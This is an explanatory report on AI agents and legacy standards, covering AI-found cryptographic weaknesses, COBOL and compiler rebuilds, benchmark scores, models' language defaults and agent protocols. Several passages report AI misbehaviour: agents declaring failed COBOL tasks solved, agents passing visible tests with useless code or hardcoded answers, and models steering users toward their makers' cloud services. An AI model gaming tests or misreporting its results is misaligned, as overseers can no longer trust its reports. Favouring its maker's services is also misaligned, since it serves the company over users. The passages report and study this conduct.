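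The attack on HAWK was a mathematical advance. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate in a NIST competition to choose additional standards. Experts had reviewed it for two years without breaking it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model working with one researcher, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the symmetry halves the effective key size. Breaking the smallest version takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million.

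The attack was still impractical against larger HAWK keys and did not apply to other candidates. The designers could have doubled the key size, but this would have removed much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals. They withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack. No product used it, so withdrawing it broke nothing. Far more systems depend on the standards already in use, so their users can't abandon them that quickly.

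Breaking a scheme can also be easier to verify than replacing one. Researchers could run the attack on HAWK and see that it worked. Mythos also found an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, but that attack was too large to run. The model took about a week to find it, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

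More serious discoveries followed. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that both had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The statement does not name the affected methods.

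*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions that include two informed guesses. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, while RSA might be adequate for now. If Valsorda is right, the 27% of human connections to Cloudflare without ML-KEM rely on a weakened method, because X25519 uses a 256-bit curve, but ML-KEM still protects the hybrid connections.

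The discoveries have already changed some companies' timetables.

| Organisation or rule | Deadline for quantum-resistant cryptography |
|---|---|
| US national security systems | 1 January 2027 for new equipment |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, brought forward by several years |
| Cloudflare | End of 2027, brought forward from 2029 |
| US executive order | 2030 |
| NIST | Older methods deprecated in 2030 and disallowed in 2035 |

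The replacements are also human-built standards. NIST approved ML-KEM and ML-DSA in 2024, before AI models could do cryptographic research at this level, so AI has so far pushed people from one human design to another. AI models are now examining the new designs too, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that attacks the type of mathematics behind both. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the algorithm would take vastly more computation than the best previous attacks, which are themselves far from practical.

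The panel recommended continuing the move, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that any one method can be replaced quickly. Browsers and servers already negotiate their key agreement this way. If AI models keep breaking methods, engineers can add new methods to the browser's list and remove old ones while keeping the human-designed procedure for choosing among them.

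## AI agents translating and rebuilding old software

AI agents can now rewrite a working program in another language within a few hours, often for less than $100. When banks and tax agencies replaced old software, they paid both to write the new version and to prove that it behaved like the old one. Agents have made the writing much cheaper but have cut the cost of the proof by less. Their checks work best when the new program copies the old one's interface exactly.

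### Anthropic's COBOL announcement

According to Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (23 February 2026), organisations had put off replacing COBOL because understanding the old code cost more than rewriting it. The original programmers had retired, the documentation was out of date, and consultants could spend years tracing how everything worked. Anthropic claimed that its coding agent, Claude Code, could do most of this analysis, including mapping which programs call each other and finding less visible links, such as two programs that use the same file but never call each other. Projects would then take "quarters instead of years".

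Under the plan, the customer's engineers would choose which parts to move first, judge whether the agent's tests were good enough and identify cases that needed a human check. The agent would translate one component at a time, and the old and new code would run side by side during the transition.

IBM's shares fell 13% that day. The announcement gave no test results or example of a finished migration, and it repeated the untraceable claim that COBOL handles 95% of cash-machine transactions. IBM was already selling its own AI tool for translating COBOL into Java. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM's researchers judged that tool's translations, using fixed automatic checks and a language model that graded the code.

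Investors may also have treated COBOL and the mainframe as a single product. Mainframes also run Java, and the IRS's new Java programs for individual tax accounts run on one, so a customer can stop using COBOL and still buy IBM's machines. IBM's infrastructure business grew at a double-digit rate in the quarter of the announcement, although customers had probably ordered most of those machines before it.

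Whether agents understand old code is less settled than Anthropic's article implied. In January 2026 the research group Kalmantic tested models on 200 COBOL programs, and the general-purpose ones scored between 86% and 90%. But a high average can hide a serious gap. TechChannel, a trade publication for mainframe users, published a test in which Claude Code extracted the business rules from two COBOL programs that Medicare had used to calculate payments. In all three runs, the agent found no rules in the main payment calculation. A reviewer who read only the agent's output would not have known anything was missing.

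TechChannel blames the way an agent reads, choosing each next file on the basis of what it has already seen, with no guarantee that it visits everything. An ordinary program could reduce this problem by listing every section of the code and checking that the agent had reported on each one. It could not check that the reports were right. (Medicare's own staff and contractors had finished converting these programs to Java by January 2022, before capable coding agents existed.)

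### Two tests of COBOL translation

OpenAI said in October 2026 that developers and business customers had complained about how badly coding models handled languages such as COBOL. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduced a benchmark in which models rewrite COBOL programs in C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust. Hidden tests compare the new program's output with the old one's, byte by byte. Miranda (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* that a migration counts as a success only if it passes every test. One missing space in a report is therefore a failure. This is reasonable because other programs may depend on the exact layout.

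OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6% of migrations with little reasoning and 97.9% when it reasoned for longer. OpenAI concluded only that ChatGPT could become a tool for updating systems in daily use. If BNY Mellon translated its 112,500 COBOL programs with a 97.9% success rate, about 2,400 would come out wrong, and the bank would have to identify them.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, reported much lower scores in *Code Migration* (2026). Models translated 30 open-source command-line programs, which people operate by typing commands, among Python, Java, Kotlin, Rust and C++, for a total of 120 migrations. Another ten tasks were translations from COBOL to Java. The models worked offline from the source code, and Vals AI then ran hidden tests, roughly 100 to 400 for each command-line program. It gave zero to any submission that secretly ran the original program or had the expected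 answers written into it.

On version 1 of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 69.83%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.74%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.12%, far below its 97.9% on OpenAI's test.

OpenAI's scoring rule is stricter than Vals AI's, so the difference in rules can't explain the gap. Vals AI gives partial credit, so a translation that passes 180 of 200 tests gets 90%, whereas OpenAI would count it as a failure. A program with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 200 independent tests would average 99.9% under the Vals AI rule, but it would pass all 200 only 82% of the time.

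The choice of programs explains more. Vals AI gives the command-line programs three times the weight of the COBOL ones, so each model's COBOL score in the last column below is calculated as four times its overall score minus three times its command-line score.

| Model | Overall score, version 1 | Command-line programs | COBOL to Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.83% | 69.8% | 69.9% |
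| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.12% | 63.5% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.47% | 53.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 45.16% | 36.9% | 69.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 37.87% | 27.2% | 69.9% |

Models of very different ability all scored about 70% on COBOL, and none of the 79 models on the list scored higher. The most likely explanation is that they translated seven of the ten programs perfectly and scored zero on the other three. Those three may have had faulty tests, or they may have contained something no model could handle. Either way, GPT-6.1 Sol's results on the other seven would fit well with OpenAI's 97.9%.

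The command-line programs were harder to copy completely. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the hidden tests in 89 of the 120 migrations, but Vals AI reports that only Claude Fable 5 produced any exact copies, six in total.

Version 1.1 has revised tests and a different harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* reports new scores of 86.88% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 81.01% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.58% for GPT-6 Astra. Sonnet gained 17 points without any change to the model. If the scoring weights stayed the same, a perfect COBOL score would account for only 7.5 of those points. Problems with the tests or harness can therefore partly explain a low score on such a benchmark.

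Both tests show that the translation itself is now cheap. On version 1, GPT-6.1 Sol took about an hour and a half per migration and cost $6.51, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 took over three hours and cost $46.40.

### A C compiler for $20,000

A compiler turns human-readable code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 had written one from scratch in Rust. It was meant to compile programs written in C, a language from the early 1970s, and above all the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

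Each agent worked in an endless loop. It chose a problem, claimed it by saving a small text file in a shared folder, wrote and tested some code, merged its changes with those of the other agents, and started again with an empty memory. No agent was in charge. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they had produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. This figure leaves out the time of Carlini, who spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that let the agents see whether they were making progress.

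At first the work was easy to divide among the agents, because existing test suites contain hundreds of small C programs and each agent could take a different one that failed. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and kept overwriting each other's fixes, because the kernel was a single pass-or-fail test.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a free compiler in use since the 1980s. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random few with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, those few files were fine. If it crashed, at least one of them was faulty, and the script could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow the search. Halving the group each time finds one bad file among ten in at most four rounds. Each agent tested a different set of files and so encountered different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files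 in a particular pair, and the agents needed a further search to find those pairs.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux for three processor families, several large databases and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that AI was automating implementation, which made the design and long-term care of software more important.

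The compiler still could not replace GCC. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and it failed to build some projects. It also relied on GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that complete the final steps of making a program. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not get the agents to overcome this problem.

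One of the gaps came from an old standard. PCs with x86 processors start up in a 16-bit mode inherited from a 1978 Intel chip, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that part. An agent designing a computer from scratch would not need this mode, but anyone who wants to start Linux on existing PCs this way has to support it.

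These were the limits of one model in early 2026. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, could pass large test suites but could not compile any big project. Anthropic has released several stronger models since early 2026. Later agents may well close the gaps, particularly because they would have the same tests and working compiler to compare against.

### More compilers, games and office software

The software writer Martin Fowler described a similar project on his website in 2026. *AI in 3 Days*, a repost of the item, says that language models ported the GNU COBOL compiler, about 70,000 lines of code, to Rust in three days. The new version behaves like the original. Another repost, *AI Revolutionizes Legacy Code Migration*, misleadingly calls this a port from COBOL to Rust. The models rewrote the compiler, and the COBOL programs it compiles can stay as they are.

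This case is weaker evidence than Carlini's compiler, which anyone can download and try. Fowler heard about the port at a retreat where speakers were anonymous, and nobody has established how thorough the GNU COBOL test suite is. If the tests are thin, the port could differ from the original in ways nobody has noticed.

Hobbyists have gone further with video games. A game company normally sells only the finished program, made of processor instructions, and keeps the readable source code to itself. Hobbyists decompile the game by working backwards from the instructions to write source code that would produce them. In the strictest projects, they compile each new function with the compiler that the original developers used, and the function is done when every byte matches the same part of the game.

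Volunteer teams used to need years to decompile one game. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI agents to do it, and decomp.dev, a site for the hobby, had announced that it would close because AI had broken the hobby's community, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026). The work suits agents because they can check each result automatically against the original game, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026). An agent can try thousands of versions of a function overnight without a person checking any of them.

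404 Media reported that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products also appeared that autumn. A clone of Word is harder to verify than a game because its makers aren't trying to reproduce the same bytes. They have to compare how the two programs behave, for example by opening the same document in both. But they have a strong reason to keep the file format, since few people would want a word processor that couldn't open their existing documents or produce ones their colleagues can read.

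### Why rebuilds keep the old interface

All of these projects replaced an implementation and kept an interface.

| Rebuild | Interface it keeps | How the agents check it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBOL programs | The files and reports that other programs read | Comparison with the old program's output | The programming language |
| Carlini's C compiler | The C language and three sets of processor instructions | Test suites and GCC | The whole compiler |
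| GNU COBOL compiler | The COBOL language | Comparison with the original's behaviour | The language of the compiler itself |
| Video games | The finished game | Byte-by-byte comparison | Readable source code replaces raw instructions |

An agent translating an old program can run it to find the right output for any input. With a payroll program, for example, it can invent an employee with three jobs and a tax refund and see what the payslip should be. If the agent is designing a better payroll system, with different rules and a different file format, no existing program can supply the right answers. Someone has to decide what the new system should do, and then everyone who receives its files has to change their own software. Copying the old system avoids the need to agree on new rules and coordinate those changes.

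This sample exaggerates how often agents copy old software rather than redesign it. Vals AI and OpenAI need tasks that a computer can grade, so their benchmarks consist entirely of copying. People also told the agents what to build in all of these projects, so the results provide little evidence of what agents would choose on their own. They do show that copying is much easier to automate than redesign, which would be just as true for agents working for themselves.

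COBOL itself is a counterexample. A programming language is a standard shared by programmers and compilers, and every program that moves to Java leaves one fewer program in COBOL. Cheap translation could end COBOL's sixty years of use, one owner at a time, even though each translated program keeps its old file formats. But the programs in these tests all moved to other languages that people designed. The GNU COBOL port could instead prolong COBOL's use by giving old programs a newer compiler.

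Agents also make interfaces inside a single organisation easier to change. If they need no more than a week to edit all the programs that read a bank's shared customer file, the bank can replace that file with a modern database. It still has to test the programs together, but it has no outside partners to persuade. However cheap programming became, the bank could not change the format of its payment messages to other banks without their agreement.

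A copy may also be only the first stage. Programmers have often criticised "lift and shift", moving a system to a new platform with all its old features, because it expensively preserves features that nobody uses any more. *AI Revolutionizes Legacy Code Migration* argues that it is now a sensible way to begin, since it costs so little and makes later changes cheaper. An exact copy with thousands of tests is a much safer starting point for a redesign than a 50-year-old program that programmers are afraid to change.

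Anthropic's plan for COBOL includes wrappers, adapters that give an old component a modern interface. These create an obstacle to redesign, because once other teams build on a wrapper, the organisation has to maintain two interfaces instead of one.

In these cases, agents make an interface easy to change when one owner controls the software on both sides of it. When someone else owns the other side, agents reduce the programming work, but coordinating the change is as hard as before, so the rebuilt program will most likely keep the old interface.

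### The remaining cost of proof

If verification accounted for 40% of the cost of replacing a system, and agents did everything else for free, verification would be the only remaining cost and the total would fall by 60%. For the IRS's file of business tax records, the higher cost estimate would fall from $1.25 billion to $500 million. If the new system cut running costs by a third, it would pay for itself in about four and a half years instead of 11. A saving of that size would make many postponed projects worthwhile.

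Undocumented behaviour is one reason rebuilding old software remains expensive. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), a study for Factory, which sells a coding agent, tested agents on hundreds of tasks in old languages. The best agent solved 42.5% of them. Agents did well at fixing bugs in Java, because a Java program that fails usually stops and reports where, but a faulty COBOL program often runs to the end and prints a believable number. In one payroll task, an agent's code deducted $275 for health insurance instead of $125, and 24 of the 29 tests still passed. In 97% of failures, the agent treated the task as solved.

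That was in April 2026, when agents rarely managed to migrate COBOL at all. OpenAI's October results suggest very fast progress since. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but those that remain are still hard to see, and someone has to write a test that would expose them. Even good test suites miss things. The programmer Dan Luu once found a data-corrupting bug in zstd, a well-tested file compression program. He cites it as the kind of rare case that can go unnoticed for years and that tests drawn from a written specification are not meant to find.

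Agents can also write the tests. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) describes a method that first runs a COBOL program and its Java translation on ordinary computers, with stand-ins for the databases and other systems they normally use. An agent then searches for inputs that send the programs down branches they have not yet taken. A branch is one outcome of a decision in the code, such as what happens to a customer who is over 65. When the search stalls, another tool identifies the condition blocking it, and the agent tries to get past that condition. At each step, the method compares the two programs' outputs.

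Lingamneni tried this on three programs. On one that resembled programs companies use, the tests reached 91.9% of the branches, and the two versions matched in every accepted test on all three programs. That is a large improvement for systems that have no tests. But the programs had between 430 and 4,114 lines of code, compared with about 60 million at the Social Security Administration. The stand-ins also behave as the tester expects, but the real systems may not.

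A test can also run a branch without exposing a fault in it. In the earlier example of a bank that pays 0.01% interest a day, the old program dropped fractions of a cent and the new one rounded to the nearest cent. A test with a $1,200 balance would find no difference, because the interest is exactly 12 cents. A balance of $1,257 would expose the fault, because the interest is 12.57 cents, which the old program cuts to 12 and the new one rounds to 13. A computer-checked proof that both programs give the same result for every possible input would rule out such faults in the code itself, but it would depend on the same assumptions about outside systems.

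Organisations run the old and new systems in parallel to catch what the tests have missed, and this takes time however fast the agents are. The IRS originally wanted 38 processing cycles without a defect before it began its parallel run. A fault with a 7.6% chance of appearing in any one cycle would have about a 5% chance (0.924³⁸) of not appearing in any of the 38. So 38 clean cycles are good evidence against faults that appear more often than about once in 13 cycles, but weak evidence against a fault that appears once a year. Replaying old records speeds this up, but only for situations that have already occurred and only if the agency has kept the data.

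When the old and new systems disagree, somebody has to decide which one is right. The IRS's testers found faults in the old file as well as in the new code. An agent that copies a program byte for byte will also copy a 40-year-old mistake in somebody's pension. Correcting the mistake may raise a legal question, because the agency might owe back payments to everyone affected.

Regulators may require more evidence than any benchmark provides. Aviation authorities, for instance, accept the DO-178C standard as a way of showing that aircraft software is safe. For software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, developers have to account for every branch their tests do not reach, so 91.9% coverage would not be enough. An agent can help prepare that evidence, but the authority still has to review it.

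Managers also have to consider who pays if the new system fails. After TSB's failed move, regulators fined the bank, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined its former chief information officer £81,620 personally. A bank that used AI agents to translate its software would still be responsible to its customers, and software suppliers usually limit their liability by contract. A translation that costs $50 is therefore attractive to a manager only if somebody can show that it is safe to switch off the original.

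## The programming languages and libraries AI agents choose

In the translation projects above, people told the agents which language to use. When a user leaves the choice open, AI models often write Python and use the same few libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing a graph. The models learned to program from code people published, so they tend to write best in the languages people used most. The models' familiarity with a language can keep it in use even where no other user or program depends on it.

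### How training data favours popular languages

A popular language gains from AI models in four steps.

1. Programmers publish a large amount of code in the language, along with manuals and answers to each other's questions.
2. AI companies train models on this material, so the models see far more examples of this language than of its rivals.
3. The models make fewer mistakes in the language and use it when nobody asks for another.
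4. People publish the code that the models write, and it becomes training data for later models. Other programmers also have more reason to pick the language, because their AI tools handle it well.

A new language starts with almost none of this material, however good it is. *CangjieBench* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Cangjie, a general-purpose language from the Chinese company Huawei with little public code. The models struggled with its 248 tasks, which were translated by hand from existing benchmarks so that no model could have seen the solutions in training.

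The fourth step matters more as AI writes more of the world's code. AI's share of Python contributions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024, according to ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’*.

The loop makes a language more dominant only if models choose it more often than it appears in their training data, and the larger that difference, the stronger the loop. Suppose 60% of the existing programs for some job are in Python. Models that used Python 60% of the time would leave that share unchanged. If models instead always chose the most common language and wrote 30% of new programs, while people still used Python for 60% of the rest, Python's share of new programs would rise to 72% (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60%). If the models wrote 80% of new programs, it would rise to 92%.

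### Python by default

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured these preferences in eight older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers described five new projects for which Python is a poor fit, including a trading platform that must respond very quickly and a web server that handles many users at once. Python usually runs more slowly than languages such as C++ and Rust, and is worse at doing several things at the same time.

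Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times, for a total of 4,000 responses. Python was the most common choice in 58% of cases. No response used Rust, although programmers often choose it for this sort of work because it is fast and prevents many memory errors.

The researchers also asked each model to rank the best languages for each project. The rankings only weakly predicted which languages the models used. Some of the models' preference for Python therefore seems to be a default when they write code rather than a judgement that Python suits the job. If so, a user could correct part of it by first asking the model to compare languages and then telling it to follow its own advice.

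To study library choice, Twist and colleagues gave the models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which may have encouraged them to add unnecessary libraries, but they showed similar preferences when the prompt was worded differently.

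Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks. More than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025, so Twist and colleagues take the small number as a sign of too little variety. This evidence is less convincing than the NumPy result, because the reference solutions used only 34 libraries.

Using a well-known library is often sensible because it has better documentation and more people can maintain the program later. This mainly hurts newer libraries, which get fewer users and so fewer examples for the next model to learn from. Twist and colleagues warn that variety could keep shrinking as models learn from code that models wrote, but their study covers a single point in time and can't show whether this is happening.

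The prompts were also vaguer than most professional requests. A programmer usually names the language, and an agent working on an existing program normally continues in that program's language. Defaults matter most when someone with little experience, who is least likely to notice a bad choice, starts a new project and accepts whatever the model picks.

### Models that favour their maker's services

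Defaults can also come from sources other than popularity. Several companies that make AI models also sell cloud services, such as storage and speech recognition. A program that uses one company's service usually needs changes before it can use another's. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models steer users towards their makers' services.

Researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which several companies offered comparable services, and ran them on 13 models. Ten came from companies with a stake in one of the services: Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. The researchers counted OpenAI as having a stake in Microsoft's services because the two companies are partners. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no known connection to any of the services and served as controls.

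The measure of bias is the difference between how often a company's model chooses that company's service and how often the controls do. If Amazon's model chose Amazon in 50% of its programs and the controls did so in 30%, the bias would be 20 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' share removes the part of the preference that comes from the service's general popularity, which would also affect the controls.

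Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their maker, of up to 18.8 points, when they wrote a single piece of code. The bias reached 39.2 points when the models worked as agents and built a ten-file project. In one scenario, Amazon's Nova Pro used Amazon's message service, while the other models shown all used Google's.

Four of the ten files did jobs unrelated to the first service, so the agent was free to use another company for them. In the strongest case, an agent that had started with its maker's service used that maker again in 90.3% of these later files. This figure alone does not show that the first choice caused the later ones, because a model that generally prefers its maker would favour it in every file anyway. Staying with one company can also be reasonable, because it means one bill and one set of passwords.

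The study also doesn't show that any company intended the bias, which may arise simply because a company trains its models on more of its own manuals and code. But the result suggests that a company whose agents write a large share of new software could make its own services the standard without persuading anyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, the company that ran 350 of them could lead the rest to adopt its choice in the same way.

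### Two large programs in many languages

A default does harm only if the model would have done better with something else. In 2026 Dan Luu, who found the bug in the compression program zstd, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the same large programs in many languages.

The first program was a decoder for the Zstandard (zstd) file format. The agents had the published specification but no internet access, and Luu hid the tests from them. The second was a copy of Pandoc, which converts documents from one format to another. The agents could see some of the tests for it, but Luu graded their programs on hidden ones. Luu needed the hidden tests because, without them, some agents wrote programs that passed every visible test but were useless for anything else.

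In both tests, agents tended to write more correct programs at lower cost in popular languages, though the relationship was only weak to moderate for the Zstandard decoder. They generally did badly in relatively obscure languages and in assembly language, which people also find hard. They did not do noticeably worse in PHP, a web language known for the amount of bad code written in it, so the quantity of human code may matter more than its quality.

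A small gap in a model's knowledge can ruin its results in a language, as happened with Clojure. At the medium effort setting, 36 of 40 Clojure decoders failed tests because the agents had used a conversion that stops with an error for byte values from 128 to 255. At the highest setting, only 5 of 40 failed for this reason. Clojure scored much better on the Pandoc task, which depends less on handling raw bytes.

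Luu's results also count against the popular argument that very terse languages should be cheaper to use with AI. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and a language that needs fewer characters should use fewer tokens. In an earlier comparison on short exercises, programs in J, an extremely compact language, averaged 70 tokens. Clojure averaged 109, and C needed 2.6 times as many as Clojure. J's advantage disappeared on Luu's larger programs.

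A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose an agent uses a million tokens to read the specification, plan, write the program, test it and correct it, and the finished program accounts for 20,000 of them. A language that halved the program's length would save 1% of the total. One decoder cost about $20, so the saving on a similar job would be about 20 cents. Correcting a few extra mistakes in an unfamiliar language would easily use that up.

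These tests are a rough guide to how groups of languages compare, but they are not reliable for any single language. They cover two programs and one model. Luu had more than 100 faults in the test set-up fixed and expected that more remained. Popular languages also tend to have better tools and clearer error messages as well as more training data, so any of these could contribute to the correlation with popularity.

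### Practice tasks in place of human code

Models are not all weak in the same programming languages, so their skill in a language must depend on more than the amount of human code written in it. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) tested 24 models on the same competitive programming problems in 12 languages. The table shows four models with nearly equal scores in Python. Each figure is the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt.

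| Model | Python | C++ | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 64.0% | 65.7% | 51.7% | 43.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.6% | 65.7% | 61.9% | 43.1% |

The companies that made these models had access to much the same public code, so the differences in how well the models write Rust must come largely from how each company trained its model. GPT-OSS-20B is almost as good at Rust as at Python. Ivanova and colleagues say that models whose skill drops sharply outside Python are overfitted to it.

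Companies can improve a model's skill in a rare language by giving it practice tasks that a computer marks. For example, a task might ask for a program that counts the ways to choose some items from a larger group, so that the input "5 2" produces "10". The model writes a program in Fortran, and the computer compiles it, runs it and compares the output with the expected answer. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. The same task works in any language with a compiler, and nobody has to supply a Fortran solution.

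Researchers have used this method to train an open model with four billion parameters in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. It then rivaled other open models with 16 to 70 billion parameters.

Another method creates training data for rarer programming languages by translating code from widely used ones. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues started with functions in a widely used language and had a model write tests for them. The model then translated each function into a rarer language, while an ordinary program translated the tests. Many of the translated functions were wrong, so the researchers kept only those that passed the tests. Training on these functions improved models' performance in Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket more than other ways of retraining the same models did.

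Both methods still depend on human code, because the model learned to program from it and the second method needs existing functions to translate. But the model can now extend that skill to a language that few people ever used.

The largest improvement so far is on MultiLangBench, OpenAI's test of 20 languages. In each language, the model has to build a database engine from scratch that is compatible with SQLite, a small database used in most phones and web browsers. The languages include COBOL and Fortran, and OpenAI notes that models have much less code and documentation to learn from for these than for Python or JavaScript. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in Luu's tests, passed about 27% of the tests on average. The later GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4%, according to *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026). Luu's finding about obscure languages may therefore already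 be out of date.

Some of the gain must come from the model being better at programming in general. SQLite is also an unusually familiar target, because its source code is public and a model may partly be translating C code it saw in training. An average over 20 languages can hide a few in which the model still does badly. Even so, a 60-point increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that models will always depend on large amounts of human code, as are the high scores for COBOL migration.

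Familiarity is a much weaker source of lock-in for AI agents than it was for typists, at least for programming languages that an AI company considers worth the expense of training. Each typist had to learn a new keyboard layout separately, but once a company has paid to train a model in a language, every copy of the model has the skill. COBOL is worth the expense because banks will pay for it, but a company has less reason to train a model in a new language that has no users.

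Agents can sometimes work in a language without much training in it. In a University of Southern California experiment described by ITPro, GPT-5 solved 39% of exercises in Idris, an obscure language, on its first attempt. It solved 96% once the researchers told it about its errors and let it try again. An agent has to make these extra attempts on every new program, whereas training happens once. The extra work may be modest for a language with a strict compiler and clear error messages.

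### Languages designed for AI agents

Several programmers have designed languages for AI models to write. In January 2026 Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system project, released one called NanoLang. Its original syntax puts each operator before its values and encloses every operation in brackets, so a + b × c becomes (+ a (* b c)). A model therefore can't get the order of operations wrong. Every function must also come with tests, or the compiler rejects it. NanoLang translates programs into C, which an ordinary C compiler then turns into machine code.

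Willison, who wrote about Carlini's compiler, tried the language with Claude. With only a written guide, Claude wrote a program that did not compile. Once it could use the compiler and read example programs, it produced a working version. This is only one small program, but like the Idris result, it suggests that an agent with access to a compiler can use a language that was not in its training data.

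MoonBit, which a Chinese team launched in 2023, is a larger project that is also meant for human programmers. It keeps the parts of a program in a flat list instead of nesting them, so a model can write from top to bottom without going back to insert code. Functions in this list must declare the kinds of data they accept and return. The team also built a tool that checks code as a model generates it and rejects pieces that break the language's rules. MoonBit programs compile to WebAssembly, a compact format that browsers can run, as well as to JavaScript and processor instructions.

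NanoLang and MoonBit have far fewer users than Python. NanoLang began as one developer's experiment, and MoonBit has to compete with established languages for programmers. Both also depend on older human standards because they compile to formats that existing computers and browsers accept.

### What agents would gain from a new language

A shorter program would save agents very little, as the calculation for the decoder showed. Built-in proofs are a better reason to change languages, because they could reduce the work of verification, which is now the main obstacle to replacing old software. In Idris, for example, a programmer can state that joining a list of three items to a list of four always gives a list of seven. The compiler then rejects any version of the function that might lose an item. It doesn't check whether the programmer stated the right requirement, so a payroll program with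 a valid proof could still pay people according to the wrong rule.

Agents can get these benefits from languages that people have already designed. Idris offers proofs, and switching from C to Rust would prevent most memory errors. Luu had an agent briefly check the Pandoc copies for memory errors, and it found them in every C program and all but one of the C++ programs.

Python's main advantage is its libraries. Suppose a new language saves 20 cents per program, but 50 existing libraries must be rebuilt for it at $200 each. It would take 50,000 programs to recover the $10,000, which is more than one programmer would ever write, but a company running millions of agents could get there quickly. As rebuilding libraries gets cheaper, a new language therefore becomes plausible for a large AI company long before it makes sense for anyone else.

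Like any rebuilt software, the copied libraries would start without users to expose their faults. They would also need supporting tools, such as programs that find errors, measure speed and install updates. Agents can write these too, but each one adds new code that somebody has to verify.

Human review is another reason for agents to keep using established languages. A company responsible for its software may want employees who can read it, and far more people can read Python than NanoLang. This advantage will shrink if people stop checking agents' code line by line. Proofs could speed up that change because a reviewer might need to read only the statement of what a program guarantees, though that statement would still have to be in a language the reviewer understands.

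As with COBOL, an owner can move a program to a new language without anyone else's agreement if its file and message formats stay the same. Within one program, code in different languages can often work together if it follows C's rules for calling functions. A new language that follows these rules can use existing C libraries without rewriting them, which removes much of the work of leaving an old language. Agents would therefore have a reason to keep C's rules even if they stopped writing C.

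## The protocols and message formats agents use with one another

An agent can often pick a programming language by itself, but a message format is useful only if the recipient understands it. Since late 2024, AI companies have published several new standards for connecting agents to outside services and to each other. Their designers built almost everything on older web standards, even though few agents existed and there was little to stay compatible with. Researchers have also made models exchange internal numbers instead of text. This can be much faster, but it works only if the models match or someone has trained a translator between them.

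### One request, layer by layer

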